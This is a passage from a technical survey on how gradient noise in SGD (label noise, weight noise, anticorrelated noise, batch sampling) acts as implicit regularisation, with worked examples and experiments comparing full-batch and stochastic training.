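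Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024), in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models*, show that the typical distance from the penalised solution is of order √η. This matches the example, where a tenfold smaller step cuts the squared distance about tenfold. For small steps, the deviations are approximately Gaussian, with a covariance that solves a Lyapunov equation. Li and colleagues also prove that the effect of the starting point on GD with dropout dies out even when XᵀX is singular, as long as no input is always zero. This happens because the dropout penalty adds curvature along the flat directions, where ordinary GD never moves. They extend the analysis to SGD with a fresh example at each step, where random inputs and label errors add further scatter.

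All of this depends on applying the mask before computing the gradient. Clara and colleagues also study a simplified version that computes the full gradient and then sets random entries of it to zero. The average update is then an ordinary GD step with step size pη, so nothing shrinks the solution. The noise also disappears at the training minimiser, because the gradient there is zero. If XᵀX is invertible and the step size is small enough, the expected squared distance to the least-squares solution falls to zero exponentially fast. In the example with two correlated inputs, this version converges to (1, 1).

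## How noise moves the solution when curvature varies

On a quadratic loss, zero-mean gradient noise scatters the parameters around the GD path but leaves their mean on it. If the curvature varies, the noise also shifts the mean, usually towards flatter regions. This shift is small around a single minimum, but along a connected set of solutions it can build up until the parameters reach a different solution.

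### The shift around a single minimum

The loss e^θ − θ has gradient e^θ − 1 and a minimum at θ = 0. The second and third derivatives both equal 1 there, so the curvature increases to the right and decreases to the left. The gradient is therefore larger in magnitude to the right of the minimum than at the same distance to the left, and noise shifts the average of θ to the left. To see this, suppose SGD runs with a constant step size and zero-mean noise until the distribution of θ stops changing. The average update is then zero, so the average gradient is also zero and e^θ averages 1. Because e^θ curves upwards, θ must average less than 0.

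For a general loss, write δ = θ − θ̂ and expand the gradient around the minimum:

∇L(θ) ≈ Hδ + ½∇³L[δδᵀ]

For a fixed matrix A, ∇³L[A] is the gradient of tr(HA), so it measures how the curvature changes as θ moves. In the long run the left side averages zero, and the average of δδᵀ is about ηΓ, where HΓ + ΓH = S. Solving for the mean gives

E[θ] − θ̂ ≈ −(η/2)H⁻¹∇³L[Γ]

In the example, noise of variance 1 gives Γ = ½. With η = 0.1, the mean of the iterates moves 0.025 to the left, and their standard deviation is 0.22.

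Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the long-run mean differs from the minimiser by a term of order η, plus an error of order η². They assume a strongly convex loss with bounded second to fifth derivatives, and independent noise whose covariance varies smoothly with θ. Keslin and Wu obtain the formula above in their analysis of accumulated SGD errors. The shift in the mean explains why averaged SGD missed the minimiser in Bach and Moulines's logistic regression experiments. Averaging removes the scatter but not the shift, though combining runs with two step sizes can cancel most of the shift.

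For a single iterate, the shift rarely makes up for the scatter. In one dimension, suppose the curvature is h, the third derivative is c > 0, and the target is a distance w away on the flatter side. To leading order, the shift lowers the expected squared distance by ηΓcw/h and the scatter raises it by ηΓ. Noise therefore helps only if w is larger than h/c, the distance at which the curvature would reach zero if it kept falling at the same rate. In the example, h/c is 1. Changing the step size does not change this threshold, because both effects are proportional to η.

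### Drift along a set of solutions

The shift around a single minimum stops growing when the pull towards the minimum balances it. No such pull acts along a connected set of zero-loss solutions, so even a tiny push in the same direction at every step adds up.

Fresh label noise of variance σ² produces such a push. To see why, let fᵢ(θ) be the model's prediction on example i, and suppose the loss is half the squared error and each step uses one example.

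1. On the zero-loss set every prediction matches its recorded label, so H is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the training examples.
2. A label error ε changes the gradient by −ε∇fᵢ. The gradient-noise covariance is therefore S = σ²H, which has no component along the set.
3. The equation HΓ + ΓH = σ²H gives Γ = (σ²/2)P, where P projects onto the directions in which the loss curves. The parameters therefore scatter equally in all curved directions.
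4. This scatter makes the average gradient ½∇³L[ηΓ] = (ησ²/4)∇³L[P]. Along the set, it equals the gradient of (ησ²/4) tr H. Replacing P by the identity makes no difference there, because the curvature along the set stays at zero.
5. Multiplying by the step size gives an average movement per step of η²σ²/4 times the downhill gradient of tr H along the set.

The quantity (ησ²/4) tr H is also the average amount by which the scatter raises the training loss, since ½E[δᵀHδ] = (η/2) tr(HΓ). The parameters drift towards solutions where the same amount of scatter raises the loss less.

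In a direction of curvature h, the scatter settles within roughly 1/(ηh) steps, while the drift takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.001 and σ = h = 1, the scatter takes about a thousand steps and the drift about a million. A training curve may therefore flatten long before the parameters stop drifting.

### The penalty and the time scale

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, identified this drift and proved a local version. Their penalty is the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖², which equals tr H on the zero-loss set. They assume bounded label noise of variance 1, a model with bounded derivatives up to third order, and parameters that start within about √η of a zero-loss point. If the penalty has a nonzero slope along the set, then for small enough η the parameters move at least order η^0.4 in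 η^(−1.6) steps, with high probability. If the slope is zero, they stay within η^0.44 of the point for that many steps.

Ignoring constants, the solution moves 0.06 in about 63,000 steps when η = 0.001. This distance goes to zero with the step size because a drift of order η² per step takes about η⁻² steps to cover a fixed distance.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, cover this longer period. As η goes to zero, the position after T/η² steps approaches the position at time T of the flow

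dθ/dT = −(σ²/4) P₀∇ tr H

where P₀ projects onto the directions along the set. Every run from the same start then follows the same path, even though each step is random. The theorem requires a loss with three continuous derivatives and a smooth solution set on which H has constant rank. The start must lie in a region from which gradient flow reaches the set, and the limiting path must stay in that region. The same framework handles other kinds of noise, which can produce different penalties or random motion along the set.

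Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allow larger step sizes. They show that SGD with label noise and batch size B approximately follows GD on L + λR, where

λ = ησ²/B and R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(I − (η/2)H)

An eigenvalue h of H contributes h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + … to R. R is therefore close to ¼ tr H when the step size η is small, and it penalises the largest eigenvalues more heavily as η grows. As η approaches 2/λ_max, the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate R. Momentum multiplies the penalty's strength λ by 1/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of the previous step that it reuses, so the common choice β = 0.9 makes λ ten times as large.

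Their theorem guarantees that at some step SGD comes within γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has norm at most ε. This point need not be the flattest solution, or even a local minimum of the penalised loss. In the case they highlight, SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + γ⁻³ steps, or about a million for ε = γ = 0.1, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes that predictions are smooth, that SGD starts close to a point with nearly zero loss, and that there are no very flat regions where the loss is still positive.

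### A model with two factors

The smallest model that shows the drift has two parameters and one training example:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss. At these points, H has a single nonzero eigenvalue, u² + v², which is therefore both its trace and its largest eigenvalue. The flattest solution with positive parameters is (1, 1), where this eigenvalue is 2.

With a fresh label error ε, the noisy residual is r = uv − 1 − ε, and one step gives

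u⁺ = u − ηrv and v⁺ = v − ηru

Squaring and subtracting removes the terms of order η, because both squares contain −2ηruv:

(u⁺)² − (v⁺)² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². Because r is squared, positive and negative label errors both shrink the imbalance.

At the starting point (2, 0.5), the imbalance is 3.75 and the sharpness is 4.25. With η = 0.1 and label errors of ±0.5, the first step leads to either (2.025, 0.6) or (1.975, 0.4). Because the noise has zero mean, these two points average to the starting point, but both have an imbalance of 3.741. Later steps pull the parameters back to the curve, at a point slightly closer to (1, 1).

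On average r² is about σ², so to leading order the imbalance halves every ln 2/(η²σ²) = 277 steps. The table gives the corresponding positions on the solution curve and omits the scatter around it.

| Steps | Position (u, v) | Imbalance | Sharpness | Squared distance from (2, 0.5) | Squared distance to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 3.75 | 4.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 277 | (1.52, 0.66) | 1.88 | 2.74 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
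| 555 | (1.25, 0.80) | 0.94 | 2.21 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1,109 | (1.06, 0.94) | 0.23 | 2.01 | 1.08 | 0.007 |

GD without label noise stays at (2, 0.5), because the gradient there is zero. If it starts away from the curve, the same identity applies, but the residual soon decays to zero. From (2, 1), for example, GD reduces the imbalance by only about 1.4% before it converges.

In the long run, the noisy parameters scatter around (1, 1), with an expected squared distance of about 0.014 from that point and about 1.27 from (2, 0.5). Zero-mean noise has therefore moved the parameters close to one zero-loss solution and far from another, so whether it has reduced or increased the error depends entirely on which solution is the target.

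With half the step size, the imbalance takes four times as many steps to fall by half, about 1,109, but the final scatter is roughly half as large. A trainer who wants the drift without the scatter can keep the step size constant for a long time and then reduce it. Reducing it too early stops the drift. For example, with a step size of 0.1/t, the sum of the squared step sizes is so small that label noise would reduce the imbalance by only about 0.4%, however long training lasted.

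### Corrections for larger steps

The estimate of 277 steps treats r² as if it averaged σ². In fact it averages more, because earlier label errors have already pushed the parameters off the curve. Write q = uv − 1, so that r = q − ε. Near a solution with sharpness h, one step changes q to about (1 − ηh)q + ηhε. The variance of q settles at ηhσ²/(2 − ηh), and adding the variance of the new label error gives

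E[r²] ≈ σ²/(1 − ηh/2)

The drift speeds up by the same factor, which is 1.27 at (2, 0.5) and 1.11 at (1, 1). Allowing for the change in sharpness, the first halving takes roughly 230 steps instead of 277, and later halvings take about 250.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derives the correction near (1, 1), where h = 2. For small Gaussian label noise and step sizes below 1, the imbalance shrinks there at a rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. Simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08 closely matched this result. The penalty of Damian and colleagues implies the same factor of 1/(1 − η), since the derivative of R with respect to h is ¼ divided by 1 − ηh/2.

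At η = 1 the corrected formula gives an infinite rate and no longer applies. Hofmann uses an approximation for step sizes close to 1, which predicts a rate of about 0.676σ per step at η = 1. With σ = 0.01, the imbalance would then halve in about 103 steps, whereas the leading-order formula gives 6,931. There is no proof that the approximation holds for the original update, but in the simulation with the step size nearest 1, the measured rate was within about 1% of the prediction for σ = 0.01.

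Large steps can also produce drift without noise. At η = 0.5, GD is unstable at solutions with sharpness above 2/η = 4, such as (2, 0.5). A small displacement from that point makes the residual grow and change sign at each step, and these oscillations shrink the imbalance until the parameters reach a stable part of the curve. Hofmann's formula for the endpoint gives a sharpness of about 3.75, where the oscillations die out and GD stops. Persistent label noise would keep the parameters moving towards sharpness 2. An experiment with large steps therefore needs a noiseless GD run for comparison before anyone can attribute flatter solutions to noise.

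### When the drift improves predictions

In the two-factor model, every solution multiplies the input by uv = 1, so moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) changes no predictions. The drift can help on new data only if the zero-loss solutions make different predictions there and the flatter ones are more accurate.

Sparse regression meets both conditions. Li and colleagues write each regression coefficient as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and train u and v with fresh label noise. If every input entry is +1 or −1, then

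tr H = 4 Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)

For a given wⱼ, the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached when one of the two parameters is zero. The drift therefore leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Minimizing this sum is a standard way to recover a sparse vector, one with few nonzero entries.

Li and colleagues prove that, with label noise, on the order of κ ln d examples are enough to recover d coefficients of which κ are nonzero. The start can be almost anywhere, but the step size η must be small enough and the number of steps must be of order 1/η². By comparison, when GD starts from very large parameters, the model behaves almost like a linear one, and the expected squared error after training on n examples is at least (1 − n/d)‖w⋆‖², where w⋆ holds the true coefficients. With 1,000 coefficients and 100 examples, that is at least 90% of ‖w⋆‖². GD also favours sparse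 solutions when it starts from small parameters, so the advantage of label noise here is that the result depends much less on the start.

Blanc and colleagues report a similar effect when recovering a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise. Test error then stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η². The penalty in this problem favours low-rank matrices, which suits a low-rank target.

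There is less theory about when flatter solutions of a neural network should predict better. Damian and colleagues started an 18-layer image classifier from two solutions that fitted every training label but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. They then trained it further while randomly changing labels with probability 0.2. Test accuracy from the first solution rose to the level that ordinary SGD reached from a random start, and accuracy from the second came within one percentage point of that level. The trace of H fell as accuracy rose. This shows that label noise can move a network away from a poor solution, but the correlation does not establish that lower curvature caused the improvement.

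Label noise also moves the parameters when both layers of a wide linear network are trainable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study a network with m hidden units in which unit i has input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ. A step on input x changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² by

η²r²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (xᵀwᵢ)²)

With a single input equal to 1, this reduces to the two-factor identity. The output weights start small in a wide network, so the second term usually dominates and the input weights shrink. The paper proves that the input weights leave the region around their starting values where the network behaves like a linear model after on the order of √(ln m)/(σ²η²√m) steps. The proof requires a very small step size and a target that shrinks as the network gets wider.

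### Conditions on the steps, the start and the noise

Several of these theorems hold for all step sizes below some threshold but don't give its value, so we can't use them to check whether a practical learning rate is small enough. Damian and colleagues allow η to be large but need ησ²/B to be small, so a large η requires large batches or weak label noise.

The parameters must also be near the solution set, and the set must be smooth. Changing the label in the two-factor model from 1 to 0 makes the set non-smooth. The solutions of uv = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin, where H drops from rank one to rank zero. The penalty u² + v² is lowest there, so the drift leads towards the one point where the general theorem does not apply. Li and colleagues face a similar difficulty in sparse regression, because the solution they want has many parameters equal to zero. They need a separate argument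 to show that the flow converges to it.

The tendency towards balanced layers depends on equal label noise in every output. *Learning the identity* (2026) considers two-layer linear residual networks with two outputs whose label errors have variances λ and 2 − λ. It reports that the layers settle at singular values (the factors by which a layer stretches its input) near λ^(1/4) and λ^(−1/4). For λ = 0.0001 these are 0.1 and 10, far from balanced. With unequal label noise, S is no longer a multiple of H, and the parameters drift towards smaller gradient noise instead of a smaller tr H.

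Finally, the label errors must keep changing for the drift to continue. If the trainer records one noisy label and reuses it, the two-factor model fits that label exactly, the residual goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. Batch sampling also stops producing noise once the model fits every example. Blanc and colleagues point out that contradictory data is an exception. If the dataset contains each input twice, with labels y + a and y − a, no model can fit both. Ordinary SGD on single examples from this fixed dataset is the same process as SGD with fresh label errors of ±a, so the drift continues.

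## Matching the kind of noise to the penalty it produces

Fresh label noise moves the parameters along a set of zero-loss solutions towards a smaller trace of H. Other kinds of noise favour other solutions, and some favour none. One kind can change the solution in a few hundred steps, while another of the same variance needs thousands. Below, ε is a fresh random vector with mean zero and variance s² in each coordinate.

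### Noise added to the weights

Suppose the trainer adds ε to the weights, computes the gradient there, and then uses it to update the original weights. Each step follows the gradient of L(θ + ε), so the average step follows the gradient of the averaged loss. For small noise,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + εᵀ∇L(θ) + ½εᵀHε

The second term averages to zero. The third equals ½ tr(Hεεᵀ), and εεᵀ averages s²I, so

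E L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + (s²/2) tr H

On a quadratic loss H is constant, so the penalty is the same everywhere and the minimiser stays where it was.

In the two-factor model with loss ½(uv − 1)², the averaged loss is exactly

½(uv − 1)² + (s²/2)(u² + v²) + s⁴/2

With weight noise, the minimum for positive parameters and s² below 1 is at u = v = √(1 − s²). Weight noise therefore favours the balanced solution, but it also lowers the product uv from 1 to 1 − s². With s² = 0.01 and η = 0.1, its penalty halves the imbalance u² − v² about every 347 steps, whereas label noise of variance 0.01 would take 6,931. Halving η doubles the number of steps for weight noise and quadruples it for label noise.

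Weight noise can fail in wide networks. If both layers of a linear network receive noise with standard deviation s, each hidden unit adds a product of two random numbers to the output. With m hidden units, one output and an input of 1, these products add ms⁴ to the variance of the prediction. For s = 0.1, that is 0.01 with 100 units and 1 with 10,000. This extra variance does not depend on the parameters, so it does not move the minimiser of the averaged loss, but it makes every gradient noisier.

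In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) avoid these products by adding noise to one randomly chosen layer per step and multiplying its variance by the number of layers. The penalty stays the same for linear networks. In their test on a small synthetic regression problem, layer-by-layer noise and noise in all layers at once both reduced the penalised loss with 50 hidden units, but only the layer-by-layer method came close to its minimum with 300. On an 18-layer image classifier, layer-by-layer noise raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 94.4%, while noise in all layers at once reduced accuracy when s exceeded 0.1. These results are averages of only three runs.

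### Independent and anticorrelated noise

A trainer can instead take an ordinary gradient step and then add noise to the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + εₜ₊₁

Given θₜ, the average step is now a plain GD step with no penalty. The noise can affect later gradients only through the spread it creates in the parameters.

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, restore the penalty by subtracting the previous draw at each step:

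θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + εₜ₊₁ − εₜ

Writing zₜ = θₜ − εₜ turns this into

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇L(zₜ + εₜ)

which is exactly the weight-noise method. The same penalty, (s²/2) tr H, therefore applies to z. The parameters θₜ also contain the latest draw, which is independent of zₜ. With d parameters, their expected squared distance from any fixed point is ds² larger than that of zₜ, so it makes sense to subtract the last draw before using the model.

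On a quadratic, the long-run variance in a direction of curvature h is s²/(ηh(2 − ηh)) with independent noise and 2s²/(2 − ηh) with anticorrelated noise. For ηh = 0.01, these are 50.25s² and 1.005s². In a perfectly flat direction, independent noise produces a variance of s²t after t steps, while the anticorrelated draws cancel and leave a variance of only s².

Orvieto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a valley whose width varies:

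L(u, v) = ½v²‖u‖²

Here v is a single number and u has d entries. Every point with v = 0 has zero loss, and tr H there is ‖u‖², so flatter solutions have smaller u. Noise in v pulls u towards smaller values. With independent noise and small steps, this pull lowers ‖u‖² by about s² per step, but noise in u raises it by ds². Overall, ‖u‖² grows by about (d − 1)s² per step, so the iterates drift towards sharper solutions.

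For d = 100, s² = 0.001, η = 0.001 and ‖u‖² = 100 initially, independent noise doubles ‖u‖² in about 1,000 steps, while anticorrelated noise halves it in about 330,000. Orvieto and colleagues prove that the two methods move in opposite directions in this valley when d is large enough and the anticorrelated noise is weak enough. For general smooth losses, they show only that the gradient of the penalised loss becomes small on average, up to an error that depends on s. This does not guarantee that the method finds the flattest solution.

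They also compared the methods on three learning problems:

| Problem | Size | Noise s | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression with squared parameters | 100 coefficients, 40 examples | 0.05 | 5 |
| Recovering a matrix of rank 5 | 20 by 20 entries, 100 measurements | 0.1 | 5 |
| Image classification | 18-layer network, batches of 7,500 | several levels | 3 |

In all three problems, anticorrelated noise reached a lower tr H and better test performance than GD or independent noise. On the first two, independent noise never did better than anticorrelated noise at any of three learning rates, with three noise levels each. On the classifier, anticorrelated noise still did better after the noise level was tuned. Ordinary SGD was sometimes better early in training but finished behind anticorrelated noise.

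For the classifier, the researchers switched the noise off after 250 epochs (passes through the data) to let the network settle before measuring it. In another test, they began adding noise at epoch 75, after training with very large batches had converged to a poor solution. Anticorrelated noise then brought test accuracy close to that of SGD. The comparison shows that the correlation between successive draws matters, but it does not show that lower curvature caused the better accuracy.

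### How fast each kind of noise acts

Shalova and colleagues sort noise by whether it changes the average loss. If it does, and the change varies along the zero-loss set, the parameters take on the order of 1/(ηs²) steps to move a fixed distance. Weight noise and dropout are examples. If the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, as label noise and independent gradient noise do, only the accumulated scatter can cause drift, and moving a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/(η²s²) steps. With η = 0.001 and s² = 0.01, the two time scales are 100,000 and 100 million steps.

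Batch sampling is slower than both because its noise disappears once the model fits every example. Shalova and colleagues prove that batch sampling does not move the parameters along the set on either time scale. Adding batch sampling to label noise does not change the form of the label-noise penalty.

The table lists which zero-loss solutions each kind of noise favours. For independent noise, s² is the variance of the noise added to the gradient, before multiplication by η.

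| Noise | What it penalises | Steps needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise before the gradient | tr H | 1/(ηs²) | Extra variance in wide networks |
| Anticorrelated noise | tr H | 1/(ηs²) | The same, and the last draw stays in the parameters |
| Weights multiplied by 1 + ε | Σⱼ θⱼ²Hⱼⱼ | 1/(ηs²) | The penalty can be equal for all solutions |
| Fresh label noise, one output | tr H | 1/(η²σ²) | Slow for small steps |
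| Independent gradient noise | log of the product of H's nonzero eigenvalues | 1/(η²s²) | Random drift can outweigh the penalty |
| Batch sampling | nothing, once every example fits | none | Stops at zero loss |

Multiplying weights by random factors has an advantage over adding noise to them, because the resulting penalty does not depend on the units of each parameter. In the two-factor model, however, this penalty is 2u²v², which equals 2 at every solution, so it does not favor (1, 1) over (2, 0.5). DropConnect, which randomly sets individual weights to zero, has the same problem here. When it removes few weights at a time, its penalty at a zero-loss solution is the sum of the losses after deleting each weight in turn. Deleting either u or v gives a loss of ½ at every solution.

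Like the earlier theorems on label noise, these results assume that the step size goes to zero and that training starts near a smooth set of zero-loss parameters. For weight noise and dropout, they also assume that the noise goes to zero.

### Noise restricted to some directions

Langevin methods add independent noise in every direction. This causes a random walk along the zero-loss set, and the resulting scatter in the curved directions adds a drift along it. For gradient noise of variance s², substituting the small-step variance ηs²/(2h) into the formula for the average gradient gives a penalty of (ηs²/4) times the log of the product of H's nonzero eigenvalues.

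Projecting the noise onto the curved directions, which in the widening valley means adding noise only to v, removes the random walk to leading order but keeps this drift. Orvieto and colleagues point out that any noise in v alone leads to a flat minimum, but that the right direction is hard to know in advance. With the same settings as before and independent noise in v alone, ‖u‖² falls from 100 to 50 in about 48,000 steps, compared with 330,000 for anticorrelated noise. However, the scatter in v keeps the average training loss near 0.25 until the noise stops.

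Projecting the noise onto the curved directions also changes the penalty. In the two-factor model, gradient noise of variance s² along the curved direction has the same effect as label noise of variance s²/(u² + v²). This effect is weakest where the loss is sharpest, so at (u, v) = (2, 0.5) the projected noise reduces the imbalance 4.25 times more slowly than label noise of variance s². Projecting onto the flat directions instead would keep the random walk and remove the drift. A trainer who wants flatter solutions therefore has to estimate the curved directions, which can take a lot of computation in a large network and can be unreliable when some curvatures are close to zero.

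### Sparse regression with product parameters

In linear regression, writing each coefficient as a product of parameters does not change which predictions the model can make, but it does change how noise affects training. The simplest version uses wⱼ = θⱼ² for coefficients that are not negative. Suppose the loss is a quarter of the squared error, and let r be the prediction minus the label for the current example. One SGD step multiplies θⱼ by 1 − ηrxⱼ, so

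log wⱼ changes by about −2ηrxⱼ − η²r²xⱼ²

The first term is the usual correction. The second is never positive, so noise in r shrinks the coefficients even if it averages to zero.

With ordinary SGD, the second term fades as r goes to zero. Its total effect resembles starting GD from smaller parameters, which favours sparse solutions. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) note in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* that Pesme and others had already used this hidden structure in 2021 to explain how sampling noise affects the solution.

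Fresh label noise of variance σ² never fades. It adds an average shrinkage of η²σ²hⱼ per step, where hⱼ is the mean square of input j. Combined with the usual correction, the steps follow the slope of

average squared error + ησ² Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

This is a weighted Lasso, a regression whose penalty on the sizes of the coefficients sets many of them to zero. If each step uses all n examples with independent label errors, the errors partly cancel and the penalty is n times smaller.

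Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues analyse this full-batch version in continuous time. If the inputs meet certain conditions and the noise is not too strong, coefficients outside the sparse solution shrink to zero exponentially fast, while the others fluctuate around the Lasso solution. For standard Gaussian inputs, the penalty strength ησ²/n should be below about twice the smallest nonzero coefficient. If it exceeds about twice the largest coefficient, the noise drives every coefficient to zero.

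Their experiment had 100 coefficients, four of them nonzero, and 40 examples. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.001, both GD and SGD recovered the sparse coefficients to within about 0.0016 with label noise, but neither did without it. Recovery is slow at these settings, where an irrelevant coefficient typically takes four million steps to shrink by a factor of e.

The weights hⱼ can also lead to the wrong sparse solution. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and label 1, so every exact fit satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Among these fits, the noise penalty, which is proportional to w₁ + 4w₂, is smallest at (1, 0), whereas the ordinary Lasso penalty, w₁ + w₂, is smallest at (0, ½). Both solutions have one nonzero coefficient, but the squared distance between them is 1.25. Rescaling the inputs to have equal mean squares makes the two penalties agree.

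### Distance to the true coefficients

With a fixed dataset, the solution that label noise selects may still differ from the true coefficients w⋆. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study SGD that draws a new example at every step, with labels that follow w⋆ exactly. Writing w = u² − v², entry by entry, they track the expected loss

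R = (1/4d)(w − w⋆)ᵀK(w − w⋆)

where K is the covariance matrix of the inputs. R is therefore a squared distance to the true coefficients in the M-norm with M = K/(4d). If K = I, the average squared error per coefficient is 4R.

For Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates, R provably stays close to a predictable curve when d is large, even if the step size does not shrink as d grows. Over a fixed multiple of d steps, the gap is at most of order d^(−a) for any a below ½. Single runs of large models should therefore have nearly the same loss curve, and one can calculate it without running SGD many times.

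They also prove that a continuous approximation of SGD, started at u = v = 1 with a small enough constant step size, reduces R to zero exponentially fast with high probability. This start sets all coefficients to zero without needing tiny parameters. The result does not automatically extend to SGD over unlimited time, because the proof that SGD stays close to the approximation covers only a fixed training time.

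A small R guarantees accurate coefficients only if every input has enough variance. A small R also does not determine u and v, because adding the same amount to uⱼ² and vⱼ² leaves wⱼ unchanged. Two runs can therefore recover the same coefficients with parameters that are far apart.

### When label noise leads to sharper solutions

When label noise is uneven across several outputs, SGD favours less gradient noise instead of a smaller tr H, as in the two-output residual networks described earlier. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show how sharp the resulting solutions can be. To leading order in the step size, SGD behaves as if it minimised

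L(θ) + (η/4) E‖batch gradient‖²

At a minimum of L, the second term measures only the gradient noise, to which each output contributes according to its own label variance.

Take a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce two independent inputs of variance 1. Its weight matrices can be diag(a₁, a₂) in the second layer and diag(1/a₁, 1/a₂) in the first. Every choice of a₁ and a₂ gives the same predictions. If the label errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², the expected squared length of the gradient noise on one example is

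(σ₁² + σ₂²)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2(σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂²)

When the second output has little label noise, a large a₂ costs little in the last term. It also makes the second hidden unit's activity small, which reduces the noise that the first output's errors produce in the weight connecting them. The minimum is at aⱼ⁴ = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2σⱼ²), with these results:

| Label variances | tr H at the solution with least gradient noise | Smallest possible tr H |
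|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 145.7 | 8 |

Xu and colleagues solve the general problem for linear networks of any depth. SGD selects the flattest solution only when the label noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs, and the solution can be arbitrarily sharp when the noise is uneven enough. In their experiments, more uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch GD, the sharpening stopped, which supports the gradient-noise explanation.

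The theory identifies the solution that minimises the approximate objective but does not describe how long SGD takes to reach it. In the experiments, sharpness stopped rising when the noise was very uneven, which Xu and colleagues attribute to limited training time. They leave open whether larger learning rates would suppress the sharpening.

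## Testing whether gradient noise helps real neural networks

The theorems on drift assume tiny step sizes, linear networks or parameters that already fit the data, and few real training runs meet these conditions. Experiments on ordinary networks support a benefit from noise mainly when training repeats the same data many times in small batches. In the best-known test of that case, an explicit penalty worked as well as the noise. When every example is new, as in most language-model training, noisy gradients take less compute per step but have not led to better solutions.

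### Designing a fair comparison

A network trained with SGD could predict better than one trained with GD for the same number of passes through the data even if noise were harmful, because SGD makes many more updates per pass. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With batches of 128, SGD makes 117,000 updates in 300 passes, while GD makes 300. On a quadratic with η = 0.1, 300 updates leave 74% of the error in a direction of curvature 0.01, while 117,000 updates remove practically all of it.

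The choice of step size can also make the comparison misleading, because the best value depends on the batch size. Researchers often adjust the step size by a rule, such as multiplying it by the square root of the factor by which the batch size increases. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested 216 combinations of such rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, using Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices. The best combination differed between the two tasks. On the language model, both rules they derived from theory did worse than no adjustment once batches reached a million tokens (short pieces of text). Researchers therefore need to tune the step size separately for each noise level, with equal effort.

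Stopping time is another confounder. A run that fits the training data more slowly may predict better at a fixed stopping time only because it has overfitted less. Comparing runs at the point where each does best on separate validation data avoids this.

A clean test keeps the data, the number of updates and the tuning effort the same, and changes only the noise. Two more runs help explain any difference. GD with injected noise tests whether any noise of that size has the same effect, and GD with an explicit penalty tests whether noise achieves anything that a penalty cannot. Few experiments meet all these conditions, partly because they require so much computation. Running GD for 117,000 updates on CIFAR-10 would take 390 times as much gradient computation as the SGD run.

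### Replacing noise with a penalty

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues came close to such a test in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They started from a well-tuned SGD run and changed full-batch training step by step until it matched its accuracy. The accuracies are averages of five runs.

| Method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
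|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| GD, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| GD, longer training and a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a penalty and twice the step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping limits the length of the gradient, which keeps GD from taking very large steps where the loss is steep. Longer training, the new schedule and clipping together closed about 18 percentage points of the 20-point gap between GD and SGD. Most of the apparent benefit of noise was therefore due to SGD having optimised the loss better. With clipping, GD reached a training loss similar to SGD's, so the remaining two points reflected a difference in generalisation.

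The penalty closed that last gap. It has the same form as the term that SGD implicitly minimises, η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients, but uses fixed blocks of 32 images, so it discourages gradient variance without randomness. Adding the penalty to SGD, with blocks of the usual size, raised SGD's accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. Doubling the step size without the penalty slightly reduced GD's accuracy.

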